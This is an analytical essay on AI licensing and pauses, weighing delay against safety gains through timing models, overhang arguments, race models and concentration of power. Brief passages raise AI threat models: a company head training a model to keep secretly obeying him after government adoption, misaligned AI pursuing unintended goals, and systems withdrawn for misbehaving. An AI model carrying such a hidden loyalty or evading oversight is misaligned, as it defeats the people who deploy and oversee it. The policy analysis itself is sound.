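Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the distinction between state and step risk, gives the most direct argument that waiting is costly. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) could cure most of what kills them. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if AI cured aging. Launching a superintelligence now with a probability x of killing everyone then raises average life expectancy whenever

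(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent.

Hardly anyone faces a choice between launching now and never launching, so he adds the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger. If the initial risk is low, it is usually best to launch immediately. At higher initial risks, the best delay is mostly under ten years. It is longest when safety research is slow but still makes a difference. It is shorter when progress is very fast, because the danger soon becomes small, and usually also when progress is very slow, because waiting barely reduces the danger while people continue to die.

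The argument is based only on the interests of people who are already alive. If future generations count as well, extinction is a vastly greater loss than a few decades of delay. Bostrom had planned to analyze that case, but in the preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he writes that he left it for future work that might never get done. When a reader on LessWrong worried that people would quote the paper as general support for acceleration, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people was the correct moral view, or the one he would endorse all things considered. He thought it might form part of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the acceleration he sees in the paper "abhorrent" under present circumstances.

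Bostrom and supporters of a pause mostly agree that delay can lower the risk of catastrophe. His model assumes that it does, as long as safety research makes progress, and he uses the model to examine whether the reduction is worth the deaths in the meantime.

They disagree more about when to wait. For many of the cases he examined, Bostrom recommends developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment. On this view, a training license imposes the wait too early, before researchers have the model they need to study. He also warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

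Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) addresses catastrophe more directly. It compares the one-time risk of launching an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI as able as people across most tasks, with the risk of other catastrophes while the world waits. Waiting is better as long as another year raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the yearly risk of other catastrophes. Suppose launching now carries a 10 percent risk and another year of work would cut that to 9 percent. The chance of a safe launch would rise from 90 to 91 percent, a proportional gain of about 1.1 percent. Waiting would then be better if the yearly risk of other catastrophes were 0.2 percent, but launching would be better if it were 2 percent.

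Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few percent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

### Which months matter most

The AI Futures Project wants any available delay to come late in the automation of AI research, because mistakes are more dangerous when AI systems are more capable, and because the systems can by then help with safety research and with governing AI. A month of delay at that stage could therefore be worth much more than a month now.

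It predicts that limits on computing, such as allowing companies to spend only a fixed share of it on capability research, would add time mostly at fairly low levels of capability. A training license has a similar weakness, because a fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time. In Gan's scenario, the second half of the gain in capability takes only about three months and carries three quarters of the danger. A license that has little effect during those months would leave most of the danger in place.

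Unlike the expense of a license, the wait for one might slow development most when development is fastest. A two-month review is a modest delay when models come out every six months. But if companies were ready to start a more capable run every month, the same review before each run would make three runs take nine months instead of three. This would work only if important progress still depended on licensed runs and the government kept the rule in force despite pressure from companies and rival countries to hurry.

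The AI Futures Project suggests a rule aimed directly at the late period, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow progress most at high levels of capability. But in Gan's results, a longer lag of 21 months adds 16.8 percentage points to the risk if safety research achieves nothing, because it keeps the world at the stage when having the models in use is most dangerous.

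Gan also finds that pausing earlier in the 18 months is usually better. A one-month pause with ordinary safety research lowers cumulative hazard by 0.117 if it comes at the start. The reduction shrinks as development goes on, and from month 15.9 a pause adds risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

Gan and the AI Futures Project seem to disagree here, partly because they mean different things by "early". Gan starts counting only once AI has automated software engineering. The AI Futures Project would already consider the months just after that a good time to slow down.

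There is still disagreement about how safety research changes as models improve. Gan's main scenario assumes that a month of research is equally productive throughout and that its findings never go out of date. If stronger models made the research three times as productive by the end, and half of the knowledge lost its value along the way, the best time to begin a 12-month pause would move from the start to month 9.2. Pausing then would cut the risk by 47.9 points, compared with 44.8 for pausing immediately. That gain of about three points is small given the chance of waiting too long.

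The two also differ on what happens to the current AI system during a late pause. In Gan's model, it stays in use and keeps producing state hazard. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, a company that catches a system misbehaving would withdraw it until the company has found a solution. Withdrawing the system removes much of the danger that makes a late pause so harmful in Gan's calculation. A training license does not give officials the power to withdraw systems already in use.

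Some members of the AI Futures Project think an aggressive slowdown now would clearly help, while others think it would be neutral or slightly good. Their median estimates for when AI will fully automate software engineering range from 2027 to 2030. All of them support trying moderate limits to gain experience. They also point out that a government that plans to wait may change its mind, or may not recognize the right moment to slow down until it has passed.

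Slowing development now could also give American companies time to improve their security. According to the AI Futures Project, they can't yet protect their models from thieves working for a national government. With better security, they may be able to keep later models out of rivals' hands. But the delay helps only if the companies do this work or the license requires it.

In *AI 2040*, a scenario that AI Futures Project recommends but doesn't predict, the United States and China together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That delay is on a very different scale from the wait for a license. The group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, so the United States acting alone could delay for about that long without losing its lead.

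### Can safety research use the time?

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe, as Gan acknowledges. The independent risk reports that AI companies currently allow don't help much either. The AI Futures Project notes that the report by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, contains no numerical estimate of risk.

Gan varies the productivity of safety research while keeping the models themselves equally dangerous.

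| Productivity compared with the main scenario | Risk at full speed (percent) | Risk after a 12-month pause (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 86 | 60 |
| Main scenario | 75 | 40 |
| 1.25 times | 63 | 25 |
| 1.5 times | 51 | 15 |
| 2 times | 32 | 6 |

The pause lowers the risk by 26 to 38 percentage points in every row, so its benefit depends less on the productivity of safety research than the remaining risk does. This dependence matters for a regulator that wants to use safety cases to keep risk below a fixed level. Gan considers a limit of about 5 percent a month across the industry, combined with a promise to delay development by no more than a year. In his main scenario, without any safety knowledge, the last model's hazard would be 57 times that limit, so researchers would need to halve it nearly six times. With all computing devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for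 a total of 17.2 months. Companies have 30 months, including the year of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no policy can meet both the limit on risk and the limit on delay.

There are some signs that safety work is behind. In July 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support international work on the tools needed to deliberately slow frontier development. These employees know the work well, but the letter shows their concern and doesn't measure progress in safety research.

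Other insiders are more hopeful about what a delay could achieve. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that slower development could provide another year or two for safety research and testing. By Gan's account, Amodei also thinks today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. If he is right, earlier frontier advances also helped safety, and the next ones might too. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it builds frontier models and presents them as useful for safety.

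Safety research probably needs new frontier models for some subjects but not others. Researchers can study how existing models work, improve security and develop better tests without training a larger model, but they can't directly observe a fault that appears only in a more capable one. The AI Futures Project says some safety research needs a lot of computing power, which a pause on capability work would free up. If licensing stopped large runs, researchers would still have plenty to study for months, but their work might become less productive as the delay went on. Gan's main scenario leaves out this possible decline, because it assumes research is as productive in the twelfth month of a pause as in the first.

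Safety research can also speed up progress in AI capabilities. The AI Futures Project expects most research to be a mixture of safety and capability work, and thinks a regulator would struggle to tell them apart. In its projections, using a quarter of a company's computing for safety research advances capability as much as using another 5 percent directly for capability work. The project would therefore require companies to publish what they do with the safety computing, so that none gains a private advantage by labeling capability work as safety research.

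Even with that leakage, requiring more safety research may be a better use of a license than making companies wait. In his paper on the allocation of computing, Gan tests a rule that moves computing from customers to safety research and leaves the amount for capability research unchanged. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service over the 18 months, and no new capability is delayed. The risk falls from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent with the lower starting risk. A year's delay under the common rule reduces the 75 percent risk to 47 percent, only four points lower than Gan's rule does.

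## Could a slowdown be followed by a faster, more dangerous catch-up?

A licensing requirement would limit large training runs, but companies could keep building chips, improving methods and collecting data while they waited. These accumulated resources make up the overhang. When officials grant a license, or relax or repeal the rule, developers can use all these resources at once, and the next model may be several steps ahead of the last. Researchers would have to deal with that model without having studied the ones that would normally have come in between.

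Suppose installed computing power doubles every six months and a regulator holds frontier training runs at a fixed size for 18 months. If a developer then uses the same share of its chips for training as before, its first run after the limit ends can be eight times as large as the last permitted one. Without the limit, it would have reached that size in three doublings, six months apart. This growth rate is realistic, since it equals fourfold growth a year, a little below the fivefold yearly growth of the largest runs so far.

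The first unrestricted run is no larger than the run that would have happened by then anyway. Researchers lose the time they would have had with the two smaller models, but they gain 18 months in which nobody has a larger one. The overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the lost experience matters more than the extra time. A weaker claim is that the overhang cancels part of the slowdown's benefit. *Against argument from overhang risk*, a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023, says people often don't make clear which claim they are making.

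An ordinary licensing delay produces a much smaller jump. If reviews stretch the interval between models from six months to eight, installed computation grows by about 26 percent in the extra two months, so each run is 2.5 times as large as the one before instead of twice as large. The eightfold jump happens only if a regulator refuses every larger run for 18 months and then suddenly allows them all.

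### Chips, methods and data

Under a training license, an overhang would build up mainly in chips. Developers could use new chips to serve customers, then switch those chips to training once the rule changed. Contracts with those customers might slow the switch.

Unused methods would build up less. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates how many past advances researchers could still have made under various limits on training computation, and concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow progress in methods dramatically. But developers would use most new methods straight away in the runs they could still do. If efficiency triples every year, a run after 18 months can match one that would have needed about five times as much computation at the start, and researchers can study the resulting models as they appear. Only methods that need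 a very large run to work, or to be tested, would build up unused.

Developers would also accumulate data, since they need no training license to collect text or have existing models write examples. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might produce data early and save it for later training, and lists this among the main weaknesses of a pause that lets companies keep serving customers.

Unspent money could be a fourth kind of overhang. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* counts unspent investment alongside hardware and software efficiency, and argues that reducing one overhang increases the others. A company that can't spend money on a large run now may have more to spend on a later one.

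One commenter on the LessWrong post multiplied these factors together and estimated that a three-year pause would allow a 32,000-fold jump: 64-fold from better chips, 64-fold from better methods and 8-fold from companies' willingness to spend more. Most of the gain in methods would already have reached smaller models by then, so it wouldn't be a surprise. The figure for chips is also doubtful, because it depends on three new generations in three years, each four times as good as the last. At the historical rate that critics of a pause usually cite, the computation a dollar buys would grow only 2.3-fold in that time.

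### Belrose's case against a pause

That rate comes from AI researcher Nora Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the usual statement of the argument. Belrose writes that the price-performance of graphics chips doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, computation would become 16 times cheaper during a ten-year pause and 256 times cheaper during a twenty-year pause. Existing models would also become stronger, because cheaper chips would let them generate more ideas and check more of their own output.

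Belrose thinks safety depends on researchers finding and correcting each model's faults before they build the next. When each model is only slightly stronger than the last, they can use older models they trust to help check it. A sudden jump leaves less time for this, and Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment (an AI pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) to such jumps. She also thinks they are unlikely by default, since extra computation brings diminishing returns. On this view, a pause could increase a risk that would otherwise be small by leading to a sudden jump.

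However, diminishing returns would also make the jump in capability after a pause smaller. Using eight times the computation raises capability about as much as three ordinary doublings of computation do, not eightfold.

Belrose also argues that safety research does badly without new models. Before GPT-3 in 2020, she writes, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, and their theoretical work achieved very little. She expects another pause to have a similar effect, and wrote in 2023 that researchers could already align models like GPT-4 "pretty well." The comparison with the years before GPT-3 is weaker now, because a pause beginning in late 2026 would leave researchers with models like those behind the Hugging Face breach, which have serious faults to investigate.

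### Would companies keep buying chips?

At Belrose's rate, the computation a dollar buys grows only about 1.5-fold in 18 months. The rest of the eightfold gain in the example must come from companies spending more on chips. If they stop ordering them because they can't train larger models, most of the overhang disappears.

The LessWrong post relies on this reply. It predicts that a pause would reduce spending on chip research, factories, data centers and AI research, and that fewer people would enter the field. Because progress needs all of these, the post argues, developers couldn't quickly catch up to where they would have been without the pause. Commenters objected that existing models were already valuable enough to keep demand high. One thought that a pause limited to the largest runs would leave about 90 percent of the overhang problem, and another doubted that people would avoid the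 field unless they expected a pause of five years or more.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for historical evidence in several hundred graphs of technological progress. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when industry turned to the war, and didn't resume in earnest until a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. The record then rose rapidly for two years, but that pace didn't last, and the record didn't quite reach the old trend. A LessWrong commenter on the article suggested that the US Navy might have followed a similar pattern between the world wars, though other great powers' navies did not.

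AI Impacts concludes that an overhang is uncommon and that progress after a pause would probably resume at the old pace or more slowly. Its many graphs are weaker evidence than they appear, because few technologies have gone through a government-imposed pause that later ended completely. A reader of the article also pointed out that many technologies progress only as fast as research on the technology itself, whereas AI progress may depend mostly on computation, which keeps getting cheaper.

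Jet engines improved during the pause in land speed records because air forces wanted them for planes, and cars accounted for almost none of the demand. AI accounts for a much larger share of demand for advanced chips, so stopping all AI work would hurt chip development. But a training license wouldn't stop people from using AI, and Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve. In 2026, falling demand therefore looks like weak protection against a chip overhang, although a long restriction might eventually make investors more cautious.

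Going at full speed doesn't avoid an overhang either. A developer that finishes training a model can use the same chips to run many copies of it. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that an AI that at first needs much of the world's computing power might soon discover far more efficient methods. The page accuses Sam Altman of using the overhang argument in 2023 as an excuse to hurry and then rushing to build more hardware. That is a reason to distrust his motives, but it doesn't affect how large a jump would follow a restriction.

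### A later jump may still end later

By a rough calculation from Gan's model, a 12-month pause in capability research at the start of his 18-month period would delay the end of that period by only about five months if computing power doubles every six months. Companies would restart with four times as much computing power and, by Gan's formula, finish in about 11 months what would have taken 18.

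The drawback is that they move faster through the dangerous part, making the second half of the gain in capability in about two months instead of three. If the hazard of each step rises in proportion to speed, it goes up by about 40 percent in that half. Safety research during the pause would have to remove nearly 30 percent of the hazard to make up for this. In Gan's main scenario, a year of research removes more than twice that, so the pause would still reduce the overall risk, but only if his assumption about research is right. If research were much less productive, or the catch-up more dangerous than this, Belrose would be right.

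### Lifting the restriction in stages

A government could also make the catch-up gradual. While a licensing law remains in force, officials decide on each run separately, so they can approve a doubling in size while refusing an eightfold jump. The table continues the earlier example and shows the largest run a developer may start, compared with the largest at month 0.

| Month | No license | Held for 18 months, then free | Held, then doubled every three months | Held, then doubled every six months |
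|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 16 | 16 | 8 | 4 |
| 30 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 8 |

If the limit doubles every three months, developers return to the old trend in month 30 without ever more than doubling the size of a run, but researchers get three months with each new size instead of six. If it doubles every six months, researchers get the usual six months, but the frontier stays a year behind permanently. Belrose accepts that ending the pause gradually would help, but says it can't solve the problem completely, because the hardware available for legal training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause, as it does under the three-month schedule.

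She also doubts that governments would keep to such a schedule. She expects that as other countries caught up, pressure to lift a pause would grow and it would end quickly or haphazardly. A commenter on her essay who argued for limits agreed that stopping and then removing every limit makes a fast takeoff more likely.

AI Impacts expects restrictions to last, because the coalition that won them still exists when they are due to expire and the affected industry has less money to fight them. Even when a ban ends, some of its restrictions often remain. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called a temporary halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced it after a conference at Asilomar the following year, and the rules are still stricter than before the halt.

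American AI policy has been less stable, and the federal reporting requirement for large runs lasted only 15 months. An act of Congress would be harder to remove, but if Congress repealed a licensing law, officials would lose the power to lift its restrictions in stages. Congress could guard against this by writing a phase-out schedule into the law, although a later Congress could still override it.

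### What long agreements leave behind

An overhang could grow much larger under an international agreement than under a license in one country. If the United States could wait alone for only about a year before China caught up, installed computation would grow fourfold at the rate in the example. An agreement could last for many years, and the AI Futures Project warns that the unused computation would act as "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff once the agreement collapsed. Its scenario for such an agreement therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction," a protection it considers less important for domestic rules.

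Growth in computing power could also weaken the agreement while it lasts. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country that secretly resumes development while the leader stays paused. At the start of the pause, the cheating country needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. After two years of growth in computing power, it needs only 5.74 months, which leaves the other side less time to notice and respond. These numbers come from an invented scenario, but the catch-up time would shrink under any pause that limits the use of chips and lets their number grow.

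### Evidence from recent restrictions

OpenAI and Anthropic both reported pausing some of their training in 2026, for periods of two weeks or more. These pauses show that developers can interrupt training, but they were too short to show much about catch-up. At the rate in the example, installed computation grows by about 5 percent in two weeks. Two weeks of progress would add roughly one point on Epoch AI's index, which is hard to distinguish from the uncertainty in the scores.

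The timing of later models wouldn't help much either. The companies stopped only part of their work, so they could prepare data and test methods in the meantime. If a strong model followed soon afterward, the pause might not be the reason. A better test would compare progress before and after an industry-wide halt of many months.

American export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips for much longer, yet Chinese developers have continued to release strong models, some trained with far less computation than comparable American ones. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* similarly concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow rival countries' progress in methods. But the chip shortage may not have caused China's progress. The AI Futures Project attributes much of it to distilling American models and using methods that Americans discovered.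 Followers would have less to copy if licensing held back the leading American companies.

Export controls also test only the first half of the overhang argument, which is about what developers do while they are short of computing power. To test the second half, researchers would have to observe what those developers do after suddenly getting all the chips they want.

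## Is a frontier with fewer developers safer?

Licensing could change the risk of catastrophe by reducing the number of leading developers, even if it didn't slow the ones that remained. The LessWrong commenter counted having fewer developers as a benefit, usually defended on the grounds that competition encourages companies to cut safety work. A company that does this to finish sooner keeps the whole reward for arriving first but shares the added danger with its rivals and everyone else. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how companies in this position could keep cutting safety until winning the race was barely worth the risk. The argument assumes that a dollar spent on safety adds less to speed than a dollar spent elsewhere.

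The companies know about the problem. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI worries about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said he thought so. According to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

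### When caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) gives a simple model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, c, is a random number between 0 and μ, and each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

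If n teams compete and none knows how capable any team is, including itself, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ / (e × n)

or zero if μ is at least e × n. With μ and e both at 1, the chance is 50 percent for two teams, 67 percent for three and 80 percent for five. Halving the enmity lowers the figure for five teams to 60 percent and removes the danger for two. A higher μ also helps, because teams gain little by skimping on safety when skill decides the race.

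More teams can also make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. For example, with e at 0.5 and μ at 5, the formula for this case gives a 3 percent chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team. With e at 1, a lead of 0.3 gives a 70 percent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.6 gives 40 percent. This supports the commenter's idea that keeping others from catching up helps, because a leader with nobody close behind can be careful without being overtaken. But a license mostly burdens companies that are already well behind. It would do little to widen the gaps between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose rivalry matters most here.

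### What a month of delay costs one company

Gan estimates how strong the pressure to hurry might be. In his model of the 18-month period described earlier, each company chooses how much of its computing to spend on capability research. Let V be the amount by which the cumulative hazard would fall if every company arrived a month later. A company that waits alone lowers the hazard by only V/N, where N is the number of companies, because the others carry on. It therefore accepts the delay only if

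V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The monthly discount rate, r, is 0.25 percent. The parameter κ measures how much an early arrival helps a company win the commercial prize. Gan sets it at 0.075 a month, so a one-year head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by 2.5. He sets π, the prize's share of the whole industry's final value, at 0.5.

With three companies, the right-hand side is the sum of 0.25 percent from discounting, 0.50 percent from each company counting only its own third of the hazard, and 7.5 percent from the contest for the prize. A company will wait a month only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the cumulative hazard by at least about 0.083. Under a common rule that maximized their combined payoff, the companies would wait if the delay cut the hazard by at least 0.0025, since one of them wins the prize whatever the date. If a month's delay would cut the hazard by 0.05,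 the companies would gain by waiting together, but none would wait alone.

The table shows how the number of companies changes the outcome.

| Companies | Computing spent on capability research (percent) | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11 | 27.7 | 53 |
| Three, racing | 50 | 18 | 75 |
| Four or five, racing | 95 | 14.6 | 81 |
| Three, under the best common rule | 0.06 | 69 | 6 |

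In Gan's model, going from three companies to two lowers the risk by 22 percentage points, but going from five to four doesn't change it. Gan reserves 5 percent of spending for safety, and four companies already spend all the rest on capability research. By these numbers, a license that kept a sixth company out of a field of five would achieve very little. This result depends on his assumption that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many companies there are. If each new company adds its own danger, the risk rises with every addition from one company to five.

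These percentages depend heavily on Gan's inputs. He borrowed the 75 percent and chose κ so that three companies would spend half their computing on capability research, so the model can't confirm that competition drives companies to spend that much. If arriving early matters half as much, the risk with three companies is 49 percent, lower than with two companies in the main scenario. If it matters twice as much, the risk is 81 percent.

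How long an early lead lasts therefore matters as much as the number of companies. RAND warns that governments could overreact to a brief lead or underestimate one that is becoming permanent. Followers currently match the frontier within months, which suggests that a lead in capability fades quickly, although the customers it attracts may stay longer.

### A shared delay and a shared limit

In Gan's contest, only differences in arrival dates affect who wins. If a license makes all three companies wait two months, each still has a one-in-three chance of the prize and gains just as much by arriving a month before the others. The delay gives safety researchers more time, but the companies keep racing afterward. If the regulator approves one company two months before its rivals, that company's odds of beating each of them rise by about 16 percent, so companies would also have a reason to compete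 for quick approvals.

Safety conditions don't end the race either. If every company had to spend 25 percent of its computing on safety research, three racing companies would spend the other 75 percent on capability research and leave none for customers. The risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4 percent. Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

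In this model, a license would slow the race only if it limited how much capability research each company does, for instance by capping its computing power. A national regulator can sometimes stop a race to the bottom this way, although *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that this is much harder between countries.

One company can't lower the risk much alone. If it cuts capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing, the level the best common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk is then 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three comply. With a milder cut to 10 percent, the risk is 68 percent if one company makes it and 52 percent if all three do.

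Gan's model leaves out several things that could change these results. Each company chooses one level of research and keeps to it, so it can't react when a rival pulls ahead. Companies also earn nothing from customers during the period. The common rule is based only on what the companies would lose in a catastrophe, so a rule based on everyone's losses would probably be stricter.

### Fewer companies with more money

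In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) also find that splitting an industry among more companies makes development faster and more dangerous. In their model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety, and competition shifts them toward speed. Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's school of public policy, that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

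That critical number also determines whether a license's cost raises or lowers the risk. Giving companies more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few companies, it can still lower the risk, because they spend some of the extra on safety. Above the critical number, more resources raise the risk. An expensive license could therefore lower the risk in a crowded industry and raise it in a small one. If it drove out some companies and left the rest with less money, the two effects could work against each other. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is nearly the opposite of an expensive license.

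It is unclear whether today's handful of leading companies is above or below the critical number. The risk also depends on how careful the developers are. In the same model, a government-backed project that puts safety first could lower the risk, partly by making private rivals more cautious. Adding a careful developer can therefore reduce the risk, so a licensing rule that happened to exclude one could raise it.

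Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Gan about restraint by one company. They find that if one company can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' response depends on the size of the prize relative to what each company would be worth without it. If the prize is small enough, a modest slowdown by one company makes the others speed up.

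### Can two companies restrain each other?

Reducing the frontier to two companies wouldn't guarantee caution. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two companies that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, g, measured as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the more advanced company is ahead of safety knowledge. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

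If the hazard from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, unconditional racing stops being a stable outcome. Between these limits, they may race or stay level with safety knowledge, depending on what each expects the other to do. With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

In one example with the hazard between the limits, the leader gets a payoff of 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 by slowing down while its rival keeps racing, so it races. Both companies would do better if they both slowed down, and a regulator that held both to a safe pace could solve this. If the companies believe the hazard is below the lower limit, even two companies race.

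Secrecy makes restraint harder. A company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, and the longer it does so, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who track a company's unreleased models. A training license would reveal large runs before they start, but so would requiring developers to notify officials and publish the notice, and they wouldn't have to wait for approval.

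Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, the danger is always lowest when nobody knows any team's capability. The results differ because their teams choose a safety level only once, so a leader that learns of a close rival can respond only by reducing safety. Real companies change their plans often and can respond when a rival speeds up, which favors openness.

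A company with no rivals could still be reckless. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that two companies always push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would. But the monopolist continues until the gain in profit no longer outweighs the added risk to that profit. Suppose one more step would permanently raise its profits by 5 percent, but with a 4 percent chance of a disaster that ended them. It would take the step even if the disaster would also kill millions of people, because its expected profits would still rise slightly (0.96 × 1.05 = 1.008).

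### Publishing everything

Gan also finds a way to stop the race without reducing the number of companies. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Each company's research would also advance all the others, so each would take into account the full hazard its own research adds. Companies would then slow to the pace that the best common rule would set.

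Real companies would keep some research private or publish it late, and either would bring back part of the race. Foreign rivals and criminals would also read the published research, and criminals, whom Gan's model leaves out, could use it to build dangerous models. Still, the finding is a problem for anyone who supports a license as a way to limit competition. Security rules in the license that made companies keep their methods secret would preserve one of the main reasons to race.

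### Power in a few hands

Opponents of licensing often fear that it would concentrate power. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who co-founded the teaching group fast.ai, thinks a license would be most dangerous if AI proved as powerful as its supporters expect. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model incapable of harm, any more than a computer or a pen, so a safety rule would limit the public to a restricted service while a few companies kept the full model. People inside those companies could use it without the restrictions and build its successor faster than outsiders could.

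Howard expects others to go to great lengths to get the same power. Some would steal a model, since models are easy to copy. Others would seek senior jobs at the companies or at the licensing board, which he thinks could become the most powerful group in the world.

Ball makes a similar argument about access in Hyperdimensional. He thinks bad outcomes are much more likely if only a very small group can use frontier AI, because the group's members would probably be powerful already and would include the federal government. He adds that this arrangement would be incompatible with a democratic republic if the public couldn't see how the group used the technology.

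At worst, someone could use AI to seize a country. Today that takes the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do their work would remove that protection. The head of an AI company might also train a model to keep secretly obeying him after the army or a ministry adopted it. If several companies had comparable systems, the others might discover the plot or help resist it. A licensing office could increase the danger if a government used it to punish companies that refused to help it seize power.

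Supporters of licensing can reply that a race also concentrates power, because somebody wins it. Having several competitors today therefore doesn't ensure that there will be several at the end. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an international race to superintelligence would threaten liberal democracy, as well as raise the risks of war and loss of control. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) concludes that if a race ended with one dominant AI system, the future would depend almost entirely on the values its makers gave it.

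A license required only for the largest training runs would add little to the concentration that expensive chips already cause. But that weakens the argument that licensing would make the frontier safer by removing competitors, since it would remove few.

Howard's claim about theft also has a partial answer, because a thief needs to break into only one company and fewer developers means fewer weak points to guard. But each remaining company would be a more valuable target, and an exclusive model would attract more determined thieves.

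### Scrutiny, shared flaws and defense

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor worry about relying on too few models, because an attacker who finds a weakness in a model used by thousands of applications can exploit them all. They also fear that one model could reject a job applicant at every company that uses it, and that a few developers could decide what people may say to chatbots and influence people's opinions. They would prefer a wide range of academics, companies and nonprofits to build and test leading models.

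Most of these harms are serious but not catastrophes in the sense used here. A shared security flaw could cause a catastrophe if the same model ran power grids and hospitals. But requiring a license to train very large models wouldn't stop people from building applications on smaller ones, and a regulator could make outside testing a condition of the license. Evaluators could also examine each model more thoroughly if there were three rather than thirty.

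Howard and Ball both think broad access improves defense. Howard imagines the best specialists in computer security and biological weapons studying threats with full access to the strongest models, rather than leaving that work to a handful of people at one company. Ball adds that companies learn how to make safeguards work from large-scale public use. For example, he argues that Anthropic could have quickly improved Fable's strict safeguards if the model had stayed public.

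But full access would also help attackers, and some defenses take a long time to build. Howard accepts that securing every benchtop DNA printer against misuse would be a big job, but thinks it would be smaller and less invasive than restricting all the world's computers. A license for runs above 10^26 FLOP would apply to far fewer computers, although he argues people could get around it by linking their home machines to train a model together.

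Ball's point about safeguards concerns who may use a finished model. Three developers that sell to everyone provide broader access than ten that may sell only to government-approved customers. A training license could reduce the number of developers without restricting their customers. Howard's complaint that only insiders have the full model would still apply unless the developers published the model.

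Howard also argues that training can't be harmful in itself, since a model does nothing until someone uses it, and that governments should regulate risky uses instead. The Hugging Face breach is a difficult case for this approach because it involved an internal test, which rules for hospitals or banks wouldn't have covered.

### Two kinds of catastrophe

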